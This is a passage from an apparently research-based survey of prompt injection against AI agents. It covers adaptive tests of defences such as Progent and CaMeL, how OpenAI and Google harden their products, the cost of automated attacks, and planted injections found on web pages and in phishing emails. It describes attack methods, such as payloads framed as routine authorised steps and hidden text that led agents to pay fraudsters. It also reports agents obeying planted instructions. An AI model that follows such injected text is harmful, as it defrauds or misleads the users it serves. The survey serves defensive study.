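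In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) attacked the model that writes Progent's rules, the only part of Progent that a payload's wording might influence. To try to get the model to permit the attacker's action, they described it in the payload as a routine step that the user had already authorised. They ran the test three times on part of AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule-writer.

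| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success rate, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success rate, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attack, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that this may be only because it was weak. It did worse than the standard attack, probably because polite wording aimed at the rule-writer was also less likely to persuade the agent. It used a single handwritten template, with no search or learning from failures. The team works for LaunchSafe, which builds its own tools on the same principle, though they are open about the attack's limits.

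With Progent as the defence, the agent completed about 40% fewer tasks. Each task also took about 15 times as many calls to the language model, because Progent had to write rules at the start and revise them after each tool call.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better test. Their attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised its payload six times per goal and learned only how often each version had succeeded. Against agents built on GPT-4o-mini, its attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence, 28.0% with PIGuard, a detector that had stopped every fixed attack, and 7.7% with Progent. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall.

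The advantage was largest when users gave vague instructions. A request to pay a named bill leaves only the details to outside text, whereas a request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves the choice of action to it too. When the action was left open, the attacker beat PIGuard in 54% of cases, because a planted task looks like any other item on a to-do list. The attacker beat Progent in at most 11% of cases for every type of request. Progent often stopped attacks by allowing the agent only to read, which protects users but may prevent the agent from completing their tasks.

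In this study, Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. Narisetty and colleagues probably saw a larger drop because a much weaker model wrote their rules and because they counted tasks completed under attack. CaMeL reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested.

The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent and a CaMeL-style control on five models, with 200 cases for each combination, and found that neither reduced attacks by more than chance could explain. Progent also cut usefulness by 64 to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. They had adapted both defences to work at the level of the command shell, a program that runs whatever commands the agent types, and they limit their conclusion to those versions. The result is still a useful warning that rules about named tools, which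 work well when one tool sends email and another reads a calendar, offer much less control when a single tool can do almost anything.

Six revisions are also far fewer than the 800 attempts SecPO faced. So the evidence favours action limits over filters, but it doesn't yet show how well action limits would work against the kind of attacker that broke the filters. Such an attacker would probably stop trying to get forbidden actions approved and look for ways to do harm with permitted ones. In Alice's case, Progent would let the agent post a false summary to her Slack account, since posting there is allowed. Narisetty and colleagues list misleading text among the harms such defences don't address, along with hidden channels through which CaMeL can leak data. They think the hardest open problem is handling tasks in which a stranger's email must determine the action, such as adding a proposed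 meeting to a calendar.

### How OpenAI and Google protect their products

Companies with products on the market combine training, filters and limits, and keep revising all three. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type for the user. Months before it published GPT-Red, OpenAI was already using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker could try each payload on a simulated Atlas agent and read the agent's reasoning before finalising it. In one demonstration, the attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

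When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and adjusts the monitoring and other safeguards around the model. One such discovery led to an update for all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI said at the time that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and that it aimed to keep raising the cost of attacks. It also advised users to avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. Ma and colleagues' results on vague requests support that advice.

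By March 2026, OpenAI was comparing prompt injection to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away money or secrets. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack that reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting and worked half the time in testing. A filter would struggle to stop such a message because it would have to detect a lie without the facts needed to check it.

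The article models its remedy on customer service, where a company caps the refunds an employee can give because it expects some callers to deceive its staff. Similarly, OpenAI looks for places where outside text could lead to a dangerous action, and puts a control on that action. For example, ChatGPT's Safe Url checks whether a link the agent is about to open would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it asks the user before opening the link, or blocks it. OpenAI describes Safe Url as one of several layers of defence, and says it doesn't make the linked page trustworthy.

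Google continually updates its defences as it finds new attacks. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company collects attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers paid for their discoveries, and public reports. Staff reproduce and catalogue each attack, and software generates variants. Google uses these to retrain its detectors, rewrite the instructions for its model-based defences, and harden Gemini itself. Because retraining takes time, a central system of fixed rules can meanwhile block a particular pattern of text, clean up links, restrict which tools can be used after one another, or require the user's confirmation. Google then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each change.

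Neither company gives success rates for its products in these accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes. Google's method also carries the risk that PIPETTE exposed. Its variants of known attacks may be rewordings of the same few tricks, and its training and validation examples come from the same generated set, so a defence could do well in validation and still fail against a new technique. Google's human testers and outside researchers are a better safeguard because they can try attacks that the generator doesn't produce.

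### Is a 99% filter any use?

Willison has long argued that partial protection is the wrong goal. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, he calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" in security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that get through and needs only one of them to steal private data. Even an attacker who sends the same payload to 10,000 inboxes gets about 100 copies past such a filter.

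The Google team he was responding to agreed that no single defence would be enough, and proposed combining automated testing, monitoring, filters and ordinary security engineering. If a filter and a model each stop 99% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But an adaptive attacker will search for wording that defeats both, so the failures may not be independent. The polite, plausible messages that still work on SecPO's model are also the kind that OpenAI says filters miss.

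Layered defences sometimes stop more attacks than they would if each layer failed independently. In Microsoft's email contest, wording that worked on the assistant also tended to trigger the filters. But the contestants had no copy of the system to practise on, and an attacker who has one is more likely to find wording that gets past both.

Willison's argument is strongest where a single success does irreversible harm, as when an agent leaks a password, and where the attacker can retry for free. It is weaker where something other than the filter limits the loss. A cap on refunds still applies after an injection succeeds, and a provider that notices thousands of failed attempts can close the attacker's account. So for an agent that holds secrets and reads strangers' messages, a filter can reduce the number of attacks but shouldn't be the only protection.

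As a fallback, OpenAI and Google both ask the user to confirm risky actions. But people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them, a weakness Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. An attacker who can't get past the software may then need only a request that looks routine to a tired user.

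## What does a successful attack cost, and is the price rising?

With the same tools, a successful attack on the best-defended models costs more than it used to. In one test, successful searches cost an average of about $6 against an older trained defence and $35 against a newer one, and the gap is far wider when failed searches are included. But attackers' tools are getting better and cheaper, so it is less clear whether real attackers pay more today than they did a year ago.

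### Fixed costs and the cost of each attempt

An attacker does some of the work only once: acquiring the skill, finding out which assistant the victim uses and which tools it has, and perhaps training an attacking model. Each attempt then takes more model queries and working time, and carries a further risk that somebody notices.

The cost per success is everything the attacker spends, failures included, divided by the number of successful attacks:

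cost per success = (F + c × N) ÷ S

- F is the total fixed cost.
- c is the average cost of an attempt.
- N is the number of attempts.
- S is the number of successes.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, S averages p × N, and the cost per success becomes F ÷ S + c ÷ p. The fixed cost per success, F ÷ S, shrinks as the number of successes grows, but c ÷ p stays the same. For example, if each attempt cost 10 cents and 0.5% of attempts succeeded, the attempts alone would cost $20 per success.

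Human attackers are expensive by this measure. The seven experts who attacked four models for 144 hours cost about $20,000, or about $7 per strategy tried and $52 per strategy that beat at least one model. Chen and colleagues' automated searches, described below, cost 3 to 15 cents per query, though a query takes much less thought than an expert's strategy.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between the queries an attacker needs for training and those it needs for each case. They ran five attackers on 1,700 test cases against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign and counted every query to the target. PISmith and RL-Hammer train an attacking model first. The other three start a new search for each case: TAP, a similar method called PAIR, and a search that Geng, Yin and colleagues introduced in *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing attacks and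 defences. The last two columns are estimates from the success rates and the sizes of the test sets.

| Attacker | Queries in training | Queries in use | Cases broken | Queries per broken case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 15,000 | 17,000 | 1,697 | 19 |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 17,000 | 1,286 | 37 |
| PAIR | 0 | 74,460 | 331 | 225 |
| TAP | 0 | 82,110 | 225 | 365 |
| PIArena's search | 0 | 194,140 | 384 | 506 |

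PISmith uses 15,000 queries in training before its first real attack, which is inefficient for an attacker who wants only a few successes. PAIR uses 225 queries per broken case, so training takes fewer queries overall only after about 70 broken cases. But PAIR broke only a fifth of the cases, so an attacker who needs to reach one particular victim may have to train anyway. These query counts also exclude the computing power that training takes.

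Higher fixed spending can make each attempt more likely to succeed. When Yin and colleagues added a second set of practice tasks, PISmith's success rate per attempt against GPT-5 nano on AgentDojo rose from 24% to 52%.

### How many attempts does a success take?

For independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Two success rates from the 2026 Gray Swan contest show how much p matters:

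- Claude Opus 4.5, p = 0.5%: 200 attempts give 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, p = 8.5%: 10 attempts give 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%.

An attacker who makes 200 attempts on Opus 4.5, the average needed for one success, has a 37% chance of failing every time. A 95% chance of success would take about 600 attempts on Opus 4.5 and 34 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Real attempts are not independent, so estimates that assume independence can be far off. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and the 13 scenarios were equally easy, the success rate would be about 1.4% per attempt in those scenarios and zero in the rest. An attacker who made 200 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would then succeed about 33% of the time, not the 63% estimated by assuming independence. Another 200 attempts would raise that only to 35%.

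The odds also change as the attack goes on, because learning from failures raises them and a closed account ends the series.

### Failed searches cost money too

Chen and colleagues ran the same automated search against several models on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, stopping at the first success or after 800 queries. Against Qwen3.6-27B with no defensive training, a successful attack took a mean of 26 queries and cost $0.88. When the same model was trained with Meta-SecAlign, the means rose to 109 queries and $5.92. With SecPO, their own training method, they were 227 queries and $34.90.

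All these averages cover only successful searches, and SecPO's come from seven. Its other 73 searches failed after up to 800 queries each, and a real attacker would have to pay for those too. The last column of the table includes the cost of failed searches, assuming each used all 800 queries at the same average price per query.

| Target | Scenarios broken, out of 80 | Mean queries (successes only) | Mean cost (successes only) | Estimated cost per success, failures included |
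|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 70 | $2.68 | $6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no defence | 65 | 26 | $0.88 | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 63 | 109 | $5.92 | $18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 164 | $8.64 | $340 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 7 | 227 | $34.90 | $1,300 |

On this estimate, a successful attack costs about 75 times as much against SecPO as against Meta-SecAlign, compared with six times as much on the published averages. The numbers are rough, because seven successes is a small sample and some failed searches may have ended early. But an average over successes certainly understates the cost more for a better defence, because more of the searches against it fail.

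The cost of a successful attack also depends on when the attacker gives up. Half of the successful searches against GPT-5.5 needed no more than 29 queries. An attacker who stopped after 29 queries per scenario would have broken five of the 80 scenarios for about $25 each, instead of nine for about $340 each. For SecPO, stopping after 96 queries would have cut the cost from $1,300 to about $300. Nobody knows the best stopping point in advance, and stopping early works only for an attacker who doesn't mind which scenarios they break.

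Attackers can also give up too early. When Google DeepMind's swarm used Gemini 4 Argon to attack Argon itself, it made an average of at least 1,000 queries for each scenario it broke within the first 150 queries of a search, counting failed searches. For scenarios broken in the next 170 queries, the average fell to about 700 at most.

### What the computing costs

Damianakis and Psounis measured cost in the working time of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run language models. Their tests against Qwen3.6-35B also separate the cost of preparing an attacker from the cost of using it:

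| Attacker | Training, GPU-hours | Each attempt, GPU-seconds | Scenarios broken on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | 0 | 0.6 | 10.4% |
| PIMiner | about 2 | about 14 | 31.9% |
| Climbing the Hill | at least 78 | 1.8 | 42.6% |

The 78 GPU-hours figure is an estimate from one measured stage of training. The released version of Climbing the Hill trained against paid commercial models, and its developers did not report what that cost. PIMiner builds a library of strategies beforehand, and each attempt is expensive because its attacking model writes about 10,000 tokens.

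Training mainly improves an attacker's first attempt. That helps little if the attacker can retry in private, but it helps a lot against a live system, where, as the paper points out, every failure risks detection.

AutoPI's results show that each additional success costs more as the easy targets run out. Its cheapest version broke 230 of 949 scenarios in 29 GPU-hours, or about 8 GPU-minutes each. The fullest version broke about 407 in 96 GPU-hours, so each additional scenario took about 23 GPU-minutes. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about 40 cents for each of the first 230 scenarios and $1.15 for each additional one.

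Claude Haiku 5.5 was a more robust target. AgentDojo's standard payload broke four of 97 scenarios on the first attempt. The fullest version of AutoPI then made up to 528 more attempts at each remaining scenario, around 48,000 in all, and broke two more.

### Why the figures don't form a price series

These numbers measure different things, so we can't put them in date order and read off a trend. For example, Geng and colleagues report that the search from PIArena takes about 8 seconds per case, with a small open model as the attacker and many cases running at once. They also report an average of 1.0 to 4.6 rounds, depending on the defence. Yin and colleagues report 114 queries per case for the same search. Seconds, rounds and queries can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, because the time depends on the hardware and a round can contain many queries.

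The targets range from a model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.5, and the definition of success also varies. In the main PIArena and PISmith tests, another language model judges whether the target's answer carried out the planted task, for example by including a phishing link. AgentDojo checks whether the agent took the attacker's action, which is harder to achieve. Chen and colleagues average over successes, while the GPU-hours for AutoPI cover whole runs.

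None of these studies measures the cost of reconnaissance, because the attackers received the user's request in advance. Damianakis and Psounis say that a real attacker rarely knows this much about the target. Real attacks therefore cost more than the studies measured, by an unknown amount.

The number of attempts, the most common measure of effort, can be misleading because some attackers use much more computing power per attempt than others. Damianakis and Psounis gave each attacker the same computing budget, which allowed up to 529 attempts per scenario by the fullest version of AutoPI, 41 by Climbing the Hill and 32 by PIMiner. At those rates, a hundred AutoPI attempts can use less computing power than ten PIMiner attempts. It is therefore fairer to compare attackers' success rates at equal computing power than at equal numbers of attempts. To track changes over time, researchers would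 also need to keep the tasks and the definition of success fixed, count the failures, and repeat the test with each year's best attacker.

Google DeepMind's swarm experiment comes closest to such a test, because Kurakin and colleagues varied the attacker and the defender on the same 100 scenarios. Their results give these limits on the price, in queries, when each search had a budget of 150:

| Attacker | Defender | Queries per broken scenario |
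|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | at most 181 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.6 Flash | at most 155 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon | at least 1,000 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | no success in 15,000 |

Argon needed at least six times as many queries to break the newer defender as the older one. When each model attacked itself, the number of queries also rose at least fivefold, so here the defence improved faster than the attack. This is the best evidence that attacks are getting harder even for attackers who keep up with newer models. But it comes from one company's models and counts queries, not dollars. Flash is also Google's cheaper line of models, so some of the difference may come from the type of model rather than its date. Against three open-weight models, Argon needed at most about 160 queries per broken scenario. Attacks have become little or no harder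 for attackers who can target people with weakly defended assistants.

### What raises the price, and what lowers it

Robust training, as with SecPO, raises the cost of a successful attack by making each attempt less likely to work. Hiding feedback also raises it by making it harder for attackers to learn from failure. They can get around this by practising on a private copy of the target, but setting up a realistic copy is a fixed cost.

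Limits on an agent's actions make some goals impossible for attackers, however much they spend. For other goals, the limits may reduce what attackers gain, which matters as much as what they spend.

Companies that sell the strongest models can also make attacks harder by training those models to refuse to help. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help construct attacks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still helped. The researchers suggest that this could give defenders a lasting advantage, because a company can test its model with a stronger attacker than outsiders can get. The advantage depends on the refusals holding up and on the models that help with attacks remaining weaker.

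Models willing to write attacks are already cheap. Chen and colleagues also released a version of their search that uses inexpensive models, with MiniMax-M3.1-Flash writing the payloads and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scoring them. A full test of 80 scenarios with 800 queries each costs less than $200, or about a third of a cent per query. The searches against SecPO cost about 15 cents per query, so the full test would cost nearly $10,000 at that rate. If the cheap version also broke seven scenarios, each success would cost less than $30 instead of about $1,300. It isn't known whether it would, because all the AgentDojo success rates in the paper come from the more expensive version.

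Published tools also lower attackers' fixed costs. SecPO, PISmith, PIArena and AutoPI all have publicly released code, and AutoPI can make its first attempt on a new target within seconds. The released code also lowers the price of defence, because small companies can use it to test their own products.

Reuse can affect the cost of an attack more than any of this, because a payload that has worked once often works again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a payload costs $1,300. If the payload succeeds 1,000 times, the search adds $1.30 to the cost of each success. If it also works on other models, the cost is spread over more successes. A provider can block the payload after noticing it, so the saving depends on how long the payload goes unnoticed.

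### When is an attack worth the money?

An attack pays, on average, when the expected gain is larger than the total spending:

n × q × V > F + n × c

- n is the number of targets.
- q is the chance that the attack succeeds on each target.
- V is the average gain from a success.
- F is the fixed cost.
- c is the spending on each target, including all the attempts made on it.

Dividing both sides by n × q, the expected number of successes, shows that the attack is profitable if a success is worth more than it costs.

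In an example with invented numbers, a fraudster spends $1,000 to find a working payload and one cent per person to send it to 10,000 people. A spy or thief spends $30,000 studying and attacking one company. A new defence then makes both attacks ten times less likely to succeed.

| Invented example | Mass fraud | One valuable target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gain from a success | $50 | $5,000,000 |
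| Total spending | $1,100 | $30,000 |
| Chance of success per target, old defence | 1% | 20% |
| Expected gain, old defence | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of success per target, new defence | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected gain, new defence | $500 | $100,000 |
| Cost per success, new defence | $110 | $1,500,000 |

The new defence makes fraud unprofitable, because each success now costs the fraudster $110 and brings in $50. An attacker after a company's most valuable secrets has only a 2% chance of success but still expects to gain more than three times the outlay. A company can therefore see ordinary fraud disappear and still be worth attacking for its secrets.

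Deterrence is also fragile because it depends on the fraudster's $1,000 fixed cost. If somebody publishes a payload that works equally well, the fraudster pays only $100 to send it and expects to gain $500. The fraud becomes profitable again even though the defence is no weaker.

The inequality describes attackers who care only about average profit. Many would also weigh the risk of arrest, which makes an attack less attractive, and a government may want information that has no market price. An attacker with one target may get only a few live attempts before the victim notices, however much money is left.

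A defender can reduce V as well as q. If limits on the agent's actions lowered the second attacker's maximum theft from $5 million to $1 million, the expected gain would fall to $20,000, less than the attack's $30,000 cost. Such limits work well for payments, where a company can set a maximum, but less well for passwords and trade secrets.

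## What attacks have been found on the open web and in email?

People have planted thousands of prompt injections on public web pages, and some in phishing emails. Most of the ones found so far are pranks or attempts by website owners to interfere with AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. A small number are meant to obtain money or data, and the main surveys report no victims. But the surveys mostly search public pages for well-known phrases, so they would miss much of what a careful attacker does.

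### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which reports a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The archive holds mostly static pages, including blogs, forums and their comments. It leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. Google said it would cover social media in a separate study.

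Software first picked out pages containing phrases common in known injections. Most of these pages were harmless, since the same phrases appear in research papers, tutorials and security articles. Gemini then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage, and whether it belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place. Finally, people checked the results. Most of the remaining injections had one of these aims:

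- **Pranks:** hidden text makes an assistant change its tone, for example.
- **Guidance:** a site owner wants AI summaries to include some extra context.
- **Search manipulation:** a business wants assistants to recommend it over its competitors.
- **Deterrence:** a site owner wants AI crawlers to leave. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.
- **Data theft:** Google found only a few of these, and its published example was a site owner's experiment.
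- **Destruction:** the text asks an assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer.

Google labels only data theft and destruction as malicious. It found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 archive than in November 2025's, but didn't publish either count. It considered the deletion commands unlikely to work, and saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods researchers published in 2025. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

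### One page in 124,000

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an academic study by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), gives the numbers that Google left out. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive for 3,963 phrases, covering 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They found 27,860 matches and, after review, accepted 12,075 as real injections. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

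The team found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The table covers all 15,387. Some injections have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect copyright or personal information | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
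| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of the disruptive injections are instructions to output nonsense, such as a string of random numbers, and only 157 contain destructive commands. Of the 13 aimed at data theft, nine are meant to extract the system's own instructions and four to extract other secrets.

A few people can account for a large part of a count of injections. 54 templates produced 95% of the injections, and one site contained 1,262 that told assistants to send their users to a particular address. That is nearly a hundred times the number of injections that attempted data theft, although the data theft attempts were spread across ten times as many hosts.

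### Scam adverts, running shoes and a $5,000 payment

Security companies have found more pages designed to get money. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes 12 cases, using data from the company's own monitoring. In four of them, the text is meant to make an agent buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan, donate or send $5,000 through PayPal.

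The clearest criminal case is a page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its code contains 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advert checker approve the page. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported attack of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case of one working against a checker in use.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten sites that monitoring by Forcepoint, another security company, flagged because they contained one of four well-known phrases. Two of the sites are meant to obtain payments, one is meant to obtain a secret key, and one contains a command to delete files. Others are meant to promote their owners or stop assistants from discussing the page. Unit 42 had already listed one of the payment sites, the $5,000 one, so adding the companies' cases together would count it twice.

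Some of the ten have more innocent explanations, though Sewani treats them all as weaponised attacks. One site has instructions for assistants to credit the author by name and keep inserting the word "cows". The page with a request for a secret key also has an instruction not to reveal a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition. The page may be part of a puzzle whose author doesn't want people to solve it with AI.

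Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two campaigns on 11 sites that were more deliberate attempts at fraud. In the first, the attacker built fake documentation for a piece of software and filled it with search terms, so that an agent looking for help with a programming error might find it. Hidden text presents a $3 licence as the solution and gives a payment link. The page can also take payment in cryptocurrency and then display a fake licence key.

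Zscaler traced nine more sites to the same GitHub account. According to SC Media, these sites use other pretexts for small payments, such as settling a copyright dispute or downloading a market analysis. One is the running-shoe site from Unit 42's list. The second campaign imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text presents the fake address as the official one.

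### Phishing emails with two readers

In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda reported a phishing campaign that tried to fool the recipient and influence their AI assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the message looks like internal correspondence and has a password-protected attachment, which ordinary security scanners struggle to inspect. It also contains hidden text. If the recipient overlooks the message, this text may lead the assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary of the inbox.

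This attack works even if the assistant has no tools, because the person does the damage by opening the attachment. Barracuda also describes an invoice with hidden text that adds a false task to the assistant's summary, telling an employee to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how many such emails it had seen or whether anyone had fallen for one.

Attackers may have tried something similar a year earlier. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes a phishing email about an expiring password that possibly contained instructions for AI security tools.

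Most hidden text in phishing emails probably has nothing to do with prompt injection, so counting every email that contains it as a prompt injection would greatly overstate the total. Barracuda has counted more than a million retail-themed phishing emails with hidden text since April 2026 (Underhill, 2026, *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*). That text is harmless filler that makes the message look safer to automated filters. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for a set of invisible characters as a sign of prompt injection, and found phishers using the characters to break up words that a filter might recognise.

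The table compares the main reports.

| Report | Source of the data | Cases | Main aims | Victim shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Public web archive | Not given | Pranks, search manipulation, deterring crawlers | No |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Public web archive and two search engines | 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts | Disruption, protecting content, detecting bots | No |
| Unit 42 | Company monitoring | 12 described, total not given | Nonsense output, destroying data, passing AI moderation | No |
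| Sewani (Forcepoint) | Company monitoring, four phrases | 10 sites | Payments, promotion, blocking assistants | No |
| Zscaler | Company research | 2 campaigns, 11 sites | Small payments, trust in a fake site | No |
| Barracuda, reported by Mascellino | Emails the company analysed | 1 campaign, size not given | Making a phishing email look genuine | No |

### From a planted payload to a victim

A planted payload works only if an AI system opens the page, the software passes the hidden text to the model, the model follows it, and the agent has a tool that can carry out the action. A scan of web pages doesn't test any of these conditions.

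Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different injection from their collection. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted text in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received a page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Commercial models with private weights followed it in five of 800 runs.

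These rates partly overstate the models' resistance. When the models received a page's full code, about a fifth of the runs failed because the page was too long for some models. But the models had no tools, so obeying the injected instructions usually did no more than spoil a summary.

Zscaler gave an agent a browser and a means of payment in a closed test with no real money. The agent paid for the fake licence when running on four of the 26 models tested: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each accepted the fake DeBank site in one of the set-ups, but no model did so when it also had the real site for comparison. The test shows that a fairly simple payload can still work on some agents, particularly if nobody has set a spending limit.

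Zscaler describes the result as "measurable real-world impact", although it comes from a laboratory. The cryptocurrency account named on the fake page had received payments, but they were larger than the page asks for, so Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the account before. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had been fooled, because the page shows the same payment options to human visitors.

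An AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then overstated the claim. The monitor's summaries are partly written by AI. Its entry on Zscaler's report, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), lists "financial losses" and classifies the harm as having already happened, although Zscaler had reported no losses from either campaign.

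Even someone who plants a payload and watches for results can find it hard to tell whether it worked. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a test on a personal website that contained invisible instructions for visiting agents to open a certain address with their own name added to it. In 11 days the address received 48 outside requests. Eleven included the code that identified the payload, but none of those included an agent's name.

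The experiment counts those 11 as partial successes. But a crawler that opens every address it finds would leave much the same record without following any instructions. One called Bytespider apparently did this, since it copied stray punctuation along with the address. The test ended early because somebody reported the hidden text to the hosting company. If a scan had reached the site before then, the test payloads would have looked like a real attack.

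### What a 32% rise can mean

Google's growth figure is hard to interpret without the number it started from. If Google found 25 malicious cases in November and 33 in February, chance alone could easily have produced the 32% rise. Chance would be very unlikely to explain the same percentage rise from 2,500 cases to 3,300.

Even a rise of several hundred might come from one site owner adding the same hidden line to every page. Khodayari and colleagues found a single promotional template on 540 pages of one host. The archive's size also varies from month to month, and Google doesn't say whether it allowed for that.

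Khodayari and colleagues looked at older copies of the pages on which they had found injections. About 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then, and 93% of those with a copy from three months earlier did. Many of the injections are therefore long-standing and not part of a new wave. But we can't calculate a growth rate from these percentages, because they leave out pages whose owners removed an injection before October 2025.

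Studies also report different mixes of aims. Attempts to destroy data make up 14.2% of the injections Unit 42 observed, while destructive commands make up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. The two teams drew on different pages and used different categories, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many cases its percentages represent.

Forcepoint, Zscaler, Barracuda and Unit 42's parent company all sell protection against these attacks and promote it alongside their findings. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) already listed prompt injection among the threats its email products could handle. Google has a different interest, since it sells AI agents and wants customers to trust them.

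Others can check that the payloads are real, because Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler published the addresses of the sites where they found them. The companies' interests are more likely to affect which cases they choose and how they describe them. Unit 42, for example, rates severity by what an injection would do if it worked. It therefore rates a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database as "critical", even if no agent with access to a database ever reads the page.

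### Weak attackers, or only visible ones?

The payloads in these collections are mostly crude, partly because of how researchers searched for them. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections directly tell the model to drop its current task, but many of their search phrases were commands of that kind. They describe their count as a lower bound. Their method can miss injections that are in other languages, in images, in disguised text or behind a login. It also misses sites that show a payload only to AI agents.

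The attacks that still work on well-defended models tend not to contain the usual phrases. Those that beat SecPO's model often presented the attacker's request as a necessary step in the user's task, and OpenAI's example read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. A search for the usual phrases would miss both. An attacker who wants one company's secrets also has little reason to put the payload on a public page, where a crawler might archive it, when an email to one employee would be enough.

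Some of the evidence does suggest that attackers were weak. Anyone planting injections on a large scale could have copied the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025, but Google had seen no significant use of them on public pages by February 2026. This suggests few serious criminals were planting injections on public web pages at the time, although they may have been using email or social media, which Google didn't search.

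Some of the frauds took more effort, though not always in the payload. The fake-licence attacker built ten sites and used search terms to attract agents that were already looking for a solution, but the hidden request was simple. The person selling military glasses worked on the wording, using several languages and encodings, but labelled each method in the page's code, where any investigator could read it.

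A simple payload can also be a sensible choice. It takes almost no effort to place on a page, and tests by Zscaler and by Khodayari and colleagues show that some models still follow its instructions. A fraudster who needs only a few vulnerable agents among thousands of visitors has little reason to develop a payload that could beat the best-defended model. A crude payload is therefore better evidence of the attacker's intended targets than of the attacker's skill.

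The scans suggest that injections on the public web were mostly amateurish up to early 2026, although some fraudsters have put more work into theirs. The scans provide almost no evidence about targeted attacks. AI companies could publish much better figures, because their records can include both the text an agent read and what it did next. Google, for example, could report how often Gemini opens a page with a planted instruction and how often it follows the instruction. Until companies publish such figures, the best evidence of actual harm comes from investigations of individual compromises.

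## Which deployed agents have been hijacked outside the laboratory?

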